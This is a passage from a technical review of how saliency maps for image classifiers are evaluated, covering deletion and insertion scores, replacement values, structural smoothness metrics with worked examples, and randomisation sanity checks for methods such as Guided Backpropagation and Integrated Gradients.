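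The formulas partly support this. At each point on the path from baseline to image, their method divides the change in output among the pixels in proportion to $\exp(g_i^2/\tau)$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature. A similar method, IDGI, divides it in proportion to $g_i^2$. Both quantities rise with $g_i^2$, so the two methods rank the pixels identically at every point, and their final rankings can differ only because of the summing along the path. On the six networks in their main comparison, the two methods' deletion scores differ by at most about 0.025. The summing can still matter, since on one network the insertion scores were 0.41 and 0.28. None of this shows that the extra stability makes the map more faithful.

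Walker and colleagues tried to repair the test by bringing the values back in. They noted that adding 10% of the maximum to every pixel of a map leaves the usual scores unchanged, although it makes irrelevant pixels look relevant. At each step $k$ they compare the model's response $\mathrm{MR}_k$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the share of the map's total magnitude used so far, $\mathrm{DR}_k$. The gap between them is a penalty. For insertion, the new score is the area under

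$$\mathrm{MR}_k - |\mathrm{MR}_k - \mathrm{DR}_k|$$

and for deletion they add the penalty instead. In their example, a photograph of a warplane, a noisy map from a form of Integrated Gradients beats a cleaner Guided Backpropagation map on plain insertion, by 0.992 to 0.975. The penalties are 0.183 and 0.067, so the order reverses, to 0.809 against 0.908.

The repair has its own weakness, because whenever $\mathrm{MR}_k$ is larger than $\mathrm{DR}_k$, the expression simplifies to $\mathrm{DR}_k$, which depends only on the map. In the warplane example, the model's response is close to its maximum almost from the start, so both final scores are essentially areas under $\mathrm{DR}$. That area equals $(1+G)/2$, where $G$ is the Gini index of the map's absolute values. The Guided Backpropagation map therefore seems to score better because of a structural property, its higher concentration.

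### What to put in place of a removed pixel

A linear model shows why the replacement value matters so much. If the output is $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$ and $r_i$ replaces pixel $i$, the output drops by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

The ideal ranking sorts the pixels by this drop. Suppose pixel A has weight 1 and value 0.9, and pixel B has weight 3 and value 0.1. If the replacement is black ($r_i = 0$), the drops are 0.9 and 0.3, so A should be deleted first. If the replacement is a blurred copy in which the two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.05, the drops are 0 and 0.15, so B should be deleted first. Both rankings are correct, but they rely on different definitions of a missing pixel.

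*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for linear models, the attribution methods with the best deletion score depend on how the pixels are altered. When pixels are replaced with zero, Integrated Gradients is among the methods with the best possible score. When random noise is added to them instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best. The paper also tests more than 15 attribution methods on a real network, using over 2,000 ImageNet images and 11 kinds of replacement, and finds that the ranking of the methods changes considerably with the kind of replacement.

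Blacking out pixels and blurring them miss different features. Blacking out a region that is already dark changes little or nothing, so a map that correctly marks the black ball in Smilkov and colleagues' example gets a poor score. Blurring removes detail but leaves broad areas of colour. *FRInGe* averages over a window 23 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, so a lake stays blue and a lawn stays green, and a model that relies on those colours would barely react.

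Blur also links the deletion score to the edge alignment score (EAS). Blurring doesn't change a pixel in a flat region, because the pixel already equals its local average. It changes pixels most near edges and in texture. A map that follows the image's edges therefore selects the pixels that blur alters most, which probably gives it an advantage on any model that responds to fine detail, so a good EAS and a good blur-deletion score are not fully independent evidence.

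Zhang and colleagues report deletion scores with pixels replaced by both zero (black) and blur, arguing that agreement between the two is more informative than either result alone. The size of a method's advantage can depend heavily on the replacement. In one of their smaller experiments, on a subset of CIFAR-10, their learned path improved on ordinary Integrated Gradients by under 2% with black (0.180 versus 0.183) and by about 19% with blur (0.313 versus 0.387).

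Removal also produces images unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls when a black patch appears, the model may have lost evidence, or it may be reacting to a strange input. Gomez and colleagues compared a model's internal representations of 100 altered bird photographs with those of 500 ordinary ones. With 40% of the image blacked out, the representations were already far from those of ordinary photographs. Blurring also shifted them, but less. The comparison uses a two-dimensional projection, which distorts distances, so it is better evidence that the representations shift than of how far they shift.

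Picard and colleagues measured how unusual an altered image is by its distance, inside the network, from the nearest training image. Among existing replacement values, those that removed more information also produced more unusual images. This affects insertion more than deletion, because insertion starts from a fully replaced image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to it. The insertion ranking of the methods hardly changed with the replacement value. This stability is not necessarily reassuring because, by their explanation, insertion mostly rewards maps that bring the image back close to the training images in the fewest steps.

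A generative model can fill the hole realistically, but the filling can itself be evidence for the class. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the snow is removed, the generative model paints in more snow. It also fills the gap with snow when the dog is removed, which adds to the evidence for "husky". They propose searching for an image that produces zero activation in the network's penultimate layer and using that as the replacement. This offered a better compromise than the standard options, but the image has to be computed separately for each model. ROAR addresses the same problem by retraining the model on altered images, and ROAD does so by filling the holes less conspicuously.

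### A case study on breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested how much the replacement value matters for breast MRI. They used 1,022 samples, each showing one breast and labelled no lesion, benign or malignant, and set aside 116 for testing. The classifier was a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and uses attention to pass information between them. It classified 57% of the test samples correctly. They converted the saliency maps to patch scores and removed patches in steps of 5%.

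They compared four kinds of removal. "Black" and "white" meant values ten standard deviations below and above the mean, outside the range of any test image. A third option was the lowest intensity in the same scan, which is closer to what most people would call black. The fourth, attention masking, removes a patch from the transformer's computation instead of painting over it. These are deletion scores for four of the methods and for a random order:

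| Ranking | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When deleted patches are filled with extreme black, no method does much better than a random deletion order, and HiResCAM does slightly worse. All of them clearly beat the random order when attention masking is used instead. Poolpol and colleagues suspect that the extreme values disrupt the model whichever patch they cover.

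The scores in the black column, from 0.346 to 0.358, fit this explanation. Each is an average over three classes. If a few black patches were enough to make the model produce the same output for every scan, its three probabilities would still sum to 1, so the average would be one third, just below the scores in that column.

Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of the methods changes with the replacement value, but the evidence for this is weaker. Gradient Attention Rollout leads when the replacement is black, and Grad-CAM leads when it is white or the lowest intensity, but the gaps are at most 0.01 and the confidence intervals overlap. The two methods stay ahead of the rest in all four columns. The more important finding is that a bad replacement value can hide the difference between a useful map and a random one.

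Some attention-based methods produce one map for all classes, so Poolpol and colleagues made class-free versions of the other methods by averaging their maps over the three classes. With attention masking, this worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random order's 0.512. The class-free version also handles negative gradients differently, so the averaging may not account for the whole change. But the result suggests that much of Grad-CAM's lead came from its maps being specific to one class, and that it is unfair to compare class-specific maps directly with class-free ones.

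### Reaching the same output by another route

A model can also produce a high output on altered images for reasons unrelated to its original prediction. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. They demonstrated it with maps built to maximise the insertion score. They optimised a soft mask at each of five replacement levels, from 10% to 90% of the image, to keep the class score as high as possible. Each mask had to lie inside the next larger one, and the final map was the average of the five.

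On ImageNet, these maps reached insertion scores of 0.729 with VGG16 and 0.849 with ResNet-50, compared with 0.453 and 0.563 for Grad-CAM. The optimised maps looked like scattered fragments, so Zhang and McMillan checked whether the network was still using the features behind its original prediction. For each image, they switched off internal feature channels one after another, always choosing the one that weakened the prediction most, until the class probability had fallen to half. Then they repeated the insertion test with those channels off.

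The optimised maps kept 79% of their insertion score on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet-50, while the other methods kept between 36% and 46%. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method, so the number of missing channels doesn't explain the result. The optimised maps mostly highlighted other features that lead to the same answer.

In another test, Zhang and McMillan started from an all-black image, which contains no evidence for any class, and optimised masks towards each of 999 classes in turn. ResNet-50 predicted the target class in 97% of the trials. The masks could draw patterns because the replacement colour wasn't black. Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks had added misleading swirls and artefacts in much the same way.

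Deletion scores revealed the problem in this case. On ImageNet, the optimised maps had the worst deletion scores of all the methods, 0.185 and 0.207, compared with 0.102 and 0.139 for Grad-CAM. Ranking the methods by insertion alone would have put the most misleading map first.

Zhang and McMillan's remedy blocks any optimisation step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. Its strictest form lowered the insertion scores to 0.512 and 0.590, and the share that survived the channel test fell to 36% and 42%, similar to ordinary methods. However, setting channels to zero for the channel test may itself put the network in an unnatural state, and a similar test on a vision transformer did not distinguish the optimised maps from those of two standard methods.

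Ordinary maps did not show the same pattern, so the finding shouldn't count against them. It applies most directly to methods that use the test as a training goal. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, trains a network to produce maps by optimising smooth approximations of deletion and insertion. A good deletion score for such a map shows that the training worked, but evidence that the map is faithful has to come from a different kind of test.

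### Scattered pixels and connected blocks

Deletion scores also depend on how the removed pixels are arranged. Ten percent of a 224-by-224 image is about 5,000 pixels. As one square block, they measure 71 by 71 and have an outline 284 pixel sides long. If they are scattered so that no two touch, they have about 20,000 exposed sides, each of which may be a sharp artificial edge. A three-by-three filter in the network's first layer would cover a removed pixel at about 5,300 of its 50,000 positions with the block, but at up to 45,000 with the scattered pixels. Scattered removal can therefore add noise to the filter's output across almost the whole image.

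With black as the replacement, removing scattered pixels can therefore do more damage per pixel than removing a connected block, even if the scattered pixels have no special importance. Insertion favours connected blocks instead, because restoring one brings back a recognisable wheel or face, whereas scattered pixels on a black or blurred background show very little until most of them are back. In deletion, scattered removal may do less damage when the replacement is blur, since blurring a single pixel leaves its sharp neighbours in place.

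Zhang and McMillan's scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet show the pattern. In this table, RISE is the attribution method from the RISE paper. It covers random parts of the image and records the model's output.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.065 | 0.154 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.117 | 0.395 |
| Plain gradient | 0.125 | 0.257 |
| RISE | 0.125 | 0.480 |
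| Grad-CAM | 0.139 | 0.563 |

Integrated Gradients, which tends to produce speckled maps, scores best on deletion and worst on insertion, while the ranking is reversed for Grad-CAM, which produces the smoothest maps. The methods differ in more than smoothness, so the table alone doesn't prove that the shape of the maps is responsible. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* examines one image, of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog. When the 10% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest were removed, the picture looked almost intact to a person, but the network's score for the breed had mostly gone. The review describes the result as an adversarial example, an image with small changes that mislead the network. Integrated Gradients had found pixels the network was very sensitive to, but not the whole pattern that made it recognise the dog.

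*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the resolution of a single method's maps. As the grid became finer, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090 and the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. Both changes fit the geometric expectation that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion, although a finer grid can also carry different information.

A deletion score depends on both which pixels a map highlights and how those pixels are arranged, so comparing a speckled map with a smooth one mixes the two effects. Ranking whole patches instead of pixels, as Poolpol and colleagues did, reduces the effect of arrangement because the test then removes pieces of the same size for every map. However, it also prevents the test from detecting detail smaller than a patch.

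## Can a map that ignores the model score well on structure?

Someone who has never run the model can draw a map with almost perfect structural scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SATV "can reward smooth maps even when they are not faithful" and that EAS doesn't measure causal relevance. They interpret SATV alongside deletion scores and completeness checks. An earlier version of their paper presented SATV as a way to assess "semantic fidelity", which a score computed without running the model can't do.

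The cited papers don't give an example of such a map or say how far apart the two kinds of score can be. The example and derivations below are original and use only arithmetic that a reader can check by hand.

### An example with eight pixels

Take an image that consists of a single row of eight pixels:

$$I = (0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1)$$

The left half is dark background and the right half is a bright object. The model's output is five times the value of pixel 2, so the output for this image is 1. Removing a pixel sets its value to 0.

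In this example, unusually, we know the correct attribution. Removing pixel 2 lowers the output from 1 to 0, and removing any other pixel changes nothing, regardless of which other pixels are missing. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley–Shubik method all put the entire attribution on pixel 2. The model resembles the horse classifier that relied on a source tag, because its output depends on one small spot in the background and not on the object.

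The first map is the object mask, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). Anyone could make it without access to the model by marking the bright pixels. It changes once, by 1, between pixels 4 and 5, where the image has its only edge, of strength 0.8. Its TV is 1, its SATV is $\exp(-10 \times 0.8) \approx 0.0003$, and its EAS is 0.8, the highest value possible for this image.

The faithful map is a spike on pixel 2. It rises by 1 and then falls by 1, both where the image is flat, so its TV and SATV are 2 and its EAS is 0.

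To compute the deletion score, we remove one pixel at a time, breaking ties from left to right, then join the outputs with straight lines and divide the area underneath by 8. If pixel 2 is the $k$-th pixel removed, the output is 1 through step $k-1$ and 0 from step $k$ on, so the score is $(k - 0.5)/8$. With the spike, pixel 2 is removed first and the score is 0.0625, the best possible. With the object mask, pixel 2 is removed sixth, after the four object pixels and pixel 1, and the score is 0.6875. A random order would average 0.5.

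| Map | Values | TV | SATV | EAS | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object mask | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.8 | 0.6875 |
| Faithful spike | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Inverted mask | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.8 | 0.1875 |
| Copy of the image | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.0003 | 0.8 | 0.6875 |
| Constant map | 0.5 everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |

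All three structural scores prefer the object mask to the spike, although the object mask does worse on deletion than a random order.

How good a map the object mask is depends on the model. If the model returned the value of pixel 6 instead, its output for this image would still be 1, and every structural score in the table would stay the same. But the object mask's deletion score would improve to 0.1875, and the deletion score of the spike on pixel 2 would worsen to 0.6875.

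### A map and its negative always tie

The inverted mask highlights exactly the pixels that the object mask leaves dark, yet the two have identical structural scores. The same is true of any map $\phi$ with values between 0 and 1 and its negative, $1 - \phi$. If two neighbouring pixels have values $a$ and $b$, then

$$|(1-a) - (1-b)| = |a - b|$$

so the size of the change is the same at every pixel. TV, SATV and EAS use nothing from the map except the sizes of its changes, so they can't distinguish a map from its negative on any image, for any model.

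The deletion orders, however, are opposite. If no values tie, the pixel that goes first under $\phi$ goes last under $1 - \phi$. For an additive model, where removing a pixel always lowers the output by the same amount whatever else is missing, we can work out what this does to the scores. Remove the top $k$ of the $n$ pixels according to $\phi$ in one copy of the image, and the top $n-k$ according to $1-\phi$ in another. Between them, the two copies have lost every pixel exactly once, so their outputs add up to $f(x) + f(r)$, where $r$ is the fully replaced image. Averaging over all the steps gives

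$$\mathrm{Del}(\phi) + \mathrm{Del}(1-\phi) = f(x) + f(r)$$

In the eight-pixel example, the right-hand side is 1. The scores of the two masks in the table add up to 0.875, because the left-to-right rule orders tied pixels the same way in both maps instead of reversing them. Breaking the ties at random gives average scores of 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1.

For an additive model, then, negating the map with the best possible deletion score gives a map with the worst possible score, and the two maps tie on TV, SATV and EAS. Deep networks are not additive, so negating a map may not exactly reverse its deletion score, but the tie on the structural metrics holds for any model.

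It is easy to get a sign wrong in code. Multiplying a signed map by −1 swaps the evidence for a class with the evidence against it, and this also leaves the scores unchanged. The tie matters for the two boat classifiers too, since a mask of the boat has the same structural scores as a mask of everything around it, including the water.

Some other structural measures also give the same score when a map is inverted. The simpler noise estimator that Myana and colleagues adapted uses a filter whose nine entries add up to zero, so subtracting a map from 1 only flips the sign of the filter's output, which the estimator then squares.

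Measures of how much of the image a map highlights can usually separate a map from its negative, but they always favour one kind of map. The complexity measure gives the better score to whichever of the two marks less of the image. Gomez and colleagues proposed a Sparsity score, which rescales a map to run from 0 to 1 and divides its maximum by its mean. The faithful spike gets a Sparsity of 8 and both masks get 2, so the right map happens to score best. A spike on any of the seven pixels the model ignores would also get 8. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that Sparsity doesn't take the model's output into account, and they designed it to complement tests that do.

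### The same ranking with a different structure

We can also hold the deletion score fixed and change the structure, by raising every value of a map between 0 and 1 to a power $p$, which preserves the ranking. Even a moderate power can lower the TV of a noisy map a lot. If neighbouring values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, their average difference after the transformation is

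$$\mathbb{E}\,|U^p - V^p| = \frac{2p}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

This equals 0.333 for the original map, 0.152 at a power of 10 and 0.019 at a power of 100. For a 224-by-224 map, the total falls from about 33,000 to about 15,000 and about 1,900, respectively. SATV falls by the same factor on average because the noise is independent of the image, but the map still ranks its pixels at random.

The trick isn't reliable at low powers. Squaring the values leaves the average difference at exactly 0.333, and a power of about 1.4 raises it slightly. The trick also doesn't change a map that contains only zeros and ones, such as the object mask. Unfortunately, it helps most with speckled maps that have many middling values, which are the maps TV is supposed to penalise.

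Combining this freedom with the inverted mask produces a map that does well on every score in the table and still misleads. Lower three of the inverted mask's values slightly, so that pixel 2 comes first:

$$(0.99,\ 1,\ 0.99,\ 0.99,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$$

This map has a TV of 1.01, an SATV of 0.02 and an EAS of 0.78. Its deletion score is 0.0625, the same as the faithful spike's. A reader would conclude from the map that the model uses the whole dark background about equally, but the model uses only one pixel of it. Good deletion and structural scores are therefore not enough to make a map trustworthy.

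Catching this map takes a test that uses its values. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define one called infidelity. For a perturbation $\mathbf{I}$ subtracted from the input, it compares the change in output that the map $\Phi$ predicts with the change that actually happens:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{I}}\Big[\big(\mathbf{I}^\top \Phi - (f(x) - f(x - \mathbf{I}))\big)^2\Big]$$

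In this form, the values of $\Phi$ are rates of change, like a gradient. If a map's values instead represent contributions to the output, and the perturbations remove one pixel at a time, infidelity is the average squared difference between each pixel's value and the drop in output when that pixel is removed. The faithful spike scores 0, the best possible score, and the misleading map scores 0.37.

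But this version of infidelity can also favour an uninformative map. A map of all zeros gets 0.125, much better than the misleading map, because it is right about the seven pixels that don't matter. The comparison also depends on scale. Multiplying the misleading map by about 0.25 would lower its infidelity to 0.09 without making it any clearer which pixel the model uses.

### Constant maps and copies of the image

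Constant maps score 0 on EAS, so it appears to guard against them. The constant map's deletion score of 0.1875 in the table is an artifact of the tie rule. Deleting tied pixels from right to left would remove pixel 2 seventh instead of second and raise the score to 0.8125.

Yeh and colleagues met the same problem with a different measure. They define the sensitivity of an explanation as the largest change in the map when the input moves by at most a small distance $r$:

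$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{MAX}} = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\|$$

They point out that a constant explanation minimises sensitivity, and they call that explanation "vacuous". A fixed picture of a bright blob in the middle of the frame, reused for every image, also has zero sensitivity, even though its pixels differ from one another. Low sensitivity still seems desirable, since a map that changes completely when the image barely changes is hard to trust. They therefore look for ways to lower the sensitivity of an existing explanation by a limited amount, and use infidelity to check that it still reflects the model's behaviour.

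A constant map would often be easy to spot, because one can't rescale it to the range from 0 to 1. Domeniconi and colleagues avoided this problem with a trivial map that is 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels, one set to 0 and the other to 1. If the two pixels are away from each other and from the border, the TV of the whole map is only 4. Placing both pixels where the image has strong edges would also give the map a low SATV and a high EAS.

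They tested this map on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks. It scored well on Average Drop, which multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the model loses. This is understandable, since multiplying an image by 0.5 mostly just dims it. The result matters because it shows that a test can run the model and still fail to check whether the map picks out the right pixels.

The near-constant map also fooled ADCC, a composite meant to prevent this kind of failure. ADCC is the harmonic mean of three quantities, each at most 1:

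- one minus the Average Drop
- one minus the complexity, as a fraction of the image
- coherency, the correlation between the map and a new map computed from the masked image

If dimming doesn't lower the model's confidence and the recomputed map comes out the same, the three quantities are 1, 0.5 and 1, and ADCC is 0.75. A map of all ones would fail because its second quantity is zero. ROAD compares removing the most important pixels first with removing the least important first. It gave low scores to both the near-constant map and a map of random values.

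A copy of the image is less obviously empty, because it shows recognisable shapes. In a single row of pixels, the changes in the copy are the image's own edges, so $s = e$ at every pixel and

$$\mathrm{EAS} = \frac{\sum e^2}{\sum e} = \bar{e} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\bar{e}}$$

This is above the chance level $\bar{e}$ whenever the image's edges differ in strength, as they do in any real photograph. The copy's SATV penalty is also small. Each pixel contributes $e\exp(-10e)$, which peaks at about 0.037 when $e = 0.1$, whereas a random map over a flat row averages 0.333 per pixel.

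In two dimensions the ceiling rises to about 0.052 per pixel, because SATV adds the map's vertical and horizontal changes but combines the image's edges in those directions as the square root of the sum of their squares. The copy's EAS can also fall below chance on contrived images, though this is unlikely in an ordinary photograph. The copy's photographic negative has the same TV, SATV and EAS, so these scores are the same whether the map highlights the bright parts of a picture or the dark ones. An edge detector's output, which Guided Backpropagation maps can resemble, is a more convincing model-free map than the copy or its negative.

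### Smooth maps can still be faithful

The object mask fails in the first example because of the model we chose. If the output were instead the average of pixels 5 to 8, it would still be 1 for this image, with each of the four bright pixels contributing a quarter. The object mask, divided by four, would then be exactly the right explanation. Its deletion score would be 0.25, the lowest possible for this model, while the spike on pixel 2 would get 0.75. If most real classifiers depend on whole objects with visible outlines, the more faithful map will often have the better structural scores. The derivations prove that these scores cannot guarantee faithfulness, but they don't show that smooth maps are usually unfaithful.

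Some evidence, however, links low SATV to better deletion scores. In a comparison of six methods on CIFAR-10 by Zhang and colleagues, SmoothGrad had the lowest SATV, at 0.022, and also the best deletion score with blur as the replacement, at 1.216. Integrated Gradients had an SATV of 0.643 and a deletion score of 1.931. With black as the replacement, SmoothGrad came third, behind two methods with higher SATV. The standard deviations of the deletion scores across images are about as large as these gaps or larger, and six methods are too few to establish a general link.

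Yeh and colleagues also found that moderate smoothing improved both sensitivity and infidelity in most of their experiments. Like SmoothGrad, their procedure collects more information about the model by averaging the explanations of nearby inputs. A smooth map produced this way may well be more faithful than the speckled one it replaces, but an identical map drawn by hand would have the same TV.

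## How can one test whether a map depends on the model at all?

Swapping the model doesn't change structural scores, so a more direct check is to see whether it changes the map. Adebayo and colleagues developed two such tests in 2018, which researchers call sanity checks or randomisation tests. One replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, and the other trains the network on randomly assigned labels.

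Comparing saliency maps with the output of an edge detector shows why such tests are necessary. An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a network or training data, so it can't explain a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for three photographs with saliency maps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. Some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, looked strikingly similar to the detected edges. The edges also fell on features that a person might expect the network to use, so a viewer could easily mistake them for an explanation.

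### Random weights and random labels

The weight test computes a map with the trained network, replaces the trained weights with random ones, and computes the map again for the same image. The cascading version randomises the weights layer by layer from the output towards the input, until no trained weights remain. This takes 17 steps for Inception v3. The layer-by-layer version randomises only one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. This helps show which layers the map depends on.

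Adebayo and colleagues also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, each on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They compared the maps before and after by rank correlation, once with signed values and once with absolute values. For ImageNet they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps with random noise, and all four scores were within 0.005 of zero.

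Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when layers were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, hardly changed, however many layers were random. In one example, the Guided Backpropagation map for a network that estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

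For the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it fitted more than 95% of them. A network can only do this by memorising, so its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps for this network looked very different from those for a network trained on the correct labels, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly but still gave positive importance to most of the digit, so a viewer might well have found them plausible.

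A method that fails these tests is unsuitable for tasks that depend on the model, such as debugging it. The method may still have some use, since a map that ignores the weights can reflect the network's architecture. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing the weight test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should satisfy.

Passing the weight test doesn't establish that a map is faithful. Suppose someone seeds a random number generator with a network's weights and displays the resulting noise as a saliency map. This map changes completely when the weights change, so it passes with an almost perfect score, but it contains no information about which pixels matter.

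### The split result for Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, gave mixed results. Their maps for a photograph of a bird still showed its outline after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many blocks of the network. The rank correlation of absolute values and the two image measures reflected this resemblance to the original maps, but the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

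Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a note on that paper that the similarity came from two choices in the analysis. It ignored the signs of the attributions, and for Integrated Gradients it included pixels whose attribution is zero only because they match the baseline. After correcting both, they found no correlation between the maps of the random and the trained network.

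A simple calculation shows how much these choices can matter. Take a black image in which a fraction $q$ of the pixels is white, and multiply it by two unrelated random gradients, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The black pixels are zero in both products. If we keep the signs, the expected rank correlation between the products is zero. If we take absolute values, the black pixels tie for last place in both maps and every white pixel ranks above them. For a large image, the rank correlation is then

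$$\rho = \frac{3(1-q)}{3(1-q) + q^2}$$

When a fifth of the pixels are white, this is 0.98, even though the two gradients are unrelated. Excluding the black pixels reduces it to zero.

Few pixels in a photograph are exactly zero, but multiplying the gradient by the image still makes dark areas faint and bright areas strong, so the boundaries between them show up whatever the gradient is. Random noise is therefore too lenient a comparison for these methods, and it is fairer to compare their maps with the same image multiplied by random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues ran a separate experiment of this kind and found that the image dominates the product, especially when most of the input is zero.

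In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that multiplying by the input makes the input's structure appear in the map, whatever the model's weights are. They caution that conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

The signed values of Integrated Gradients depend on the learned weights, so the method shouldn't count as a failure. But a heatmap of absolute values hides most of that dependence. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledge that more work is needed on how viewers interpret the difference between the two networks' maps.

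A small change can also make a failing method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients of all classes instead of using only the chosen class's gradient, and sets pixels it identifies as irrelevant to zero. With this change, gradient × input passes, and so does layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the network. The paper says only that the change "possibly" improves the maps.

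### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs its input. They started with a network that has one convolutional layer and entirely random weights. Each hidden unit $i$ compares a small image patch $y$ with a filter $w_i$, is active if $w_i^\top y > 0$, and contributes to the class score with a weight $V_i$. For a single patch, the two methods compute

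$$\text{gradient: } \sum_{i\,\text{active}} V_i\, w_i \qquad\qquad \text{Guided Backpropagation: } \sum_{i\,\text{active}} \max(V_i, 0)\, w_i$$

Both sums contain only filters that respond to the patch, and such filters resemble it slightly. If the filter weights are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, the average active filter points in the direction of the patch:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,w \mid w^\top y > 0\,] = c\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

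In the plain gradient, about half of the $V_i$ are negative, so the resemblances cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative ones, so the resemblances add up to a copy of the patch. Together, these copies reproduce the image, regardless of which class the map is meant to explain.

This works well only when the patches are small, because larger patches need many more filters. With 256 filters, the random convolutional network gave a recognisable picture of a cat. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, each taking the whole image as input, gave noise. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller image, it gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

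Training changes which parts of the image appear in a Guided Backpropagation map. Filters in the first layer of a trained network typically respond to edges, so flat patches activate few units and do not appear. The map therefore shows mostly edges and texture, which probably gives it a good edge alignment score for reasons unrelated to the predicted class.

Nie and colleagues found that the later layers of a trained VGG-16 network add little to the Guided Backpropagation map, because they combine the filtered patches in nearly the same way for every class. When slightly altering a panda photograph switched the network's prediction to "busby" (a tall fur hat), the gradient map changed considerably but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

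Convolution can produce edges in a plain gradient map too. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one three-by-three filter, passes the results through ReLU units and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a flat region the pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern can change, and the gradient changes with it, even if the network has learned nothing.

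*When Explanations Lie* (2019) finds a related problem in several other methods that modify the backward pass. The matrices they multiply on the way back to the pixels approach a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix can produce only one pattern, scaled up or down, so information from the later layers can change the strength of the map but not its shape. Of the modified methods the paper tested, only DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, avoided this problem.

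### The verdict depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a sound method can fail a sanity check because of the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network has to rely on the digit, but a random network may also react mainly to it, so the correct maps for the two networks could look alike. They suspect a similar problem in ImageNet photographs that show one centred object.

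They designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on something a random network would not single out. In one, they removed the bottom half from about half of the digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. The trained network's Guided Backpropagation map for an intact digit differed clearly from the random network's. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first and the shape for the second.

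They also placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of them determine the label. The trained network was about 77% accurate. Its maps highlighted the espresso, whereas those of a random network highlighted both pictures. Plain gradients passed all of these tests too.

The evidence is example maps, which are less convincing than similarity scores over many images. Still, it shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, which is compatible with the analysis by Nie and colleagues. Trained filters determine which patches appear in the map, so if training on a task makes the convolutional layers stop responding to the digit, the digit should fade from the map. This doesn't make the map specific to a class. It may show what the filters respond to without showing why the network scored "panda" higher than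 "busby".

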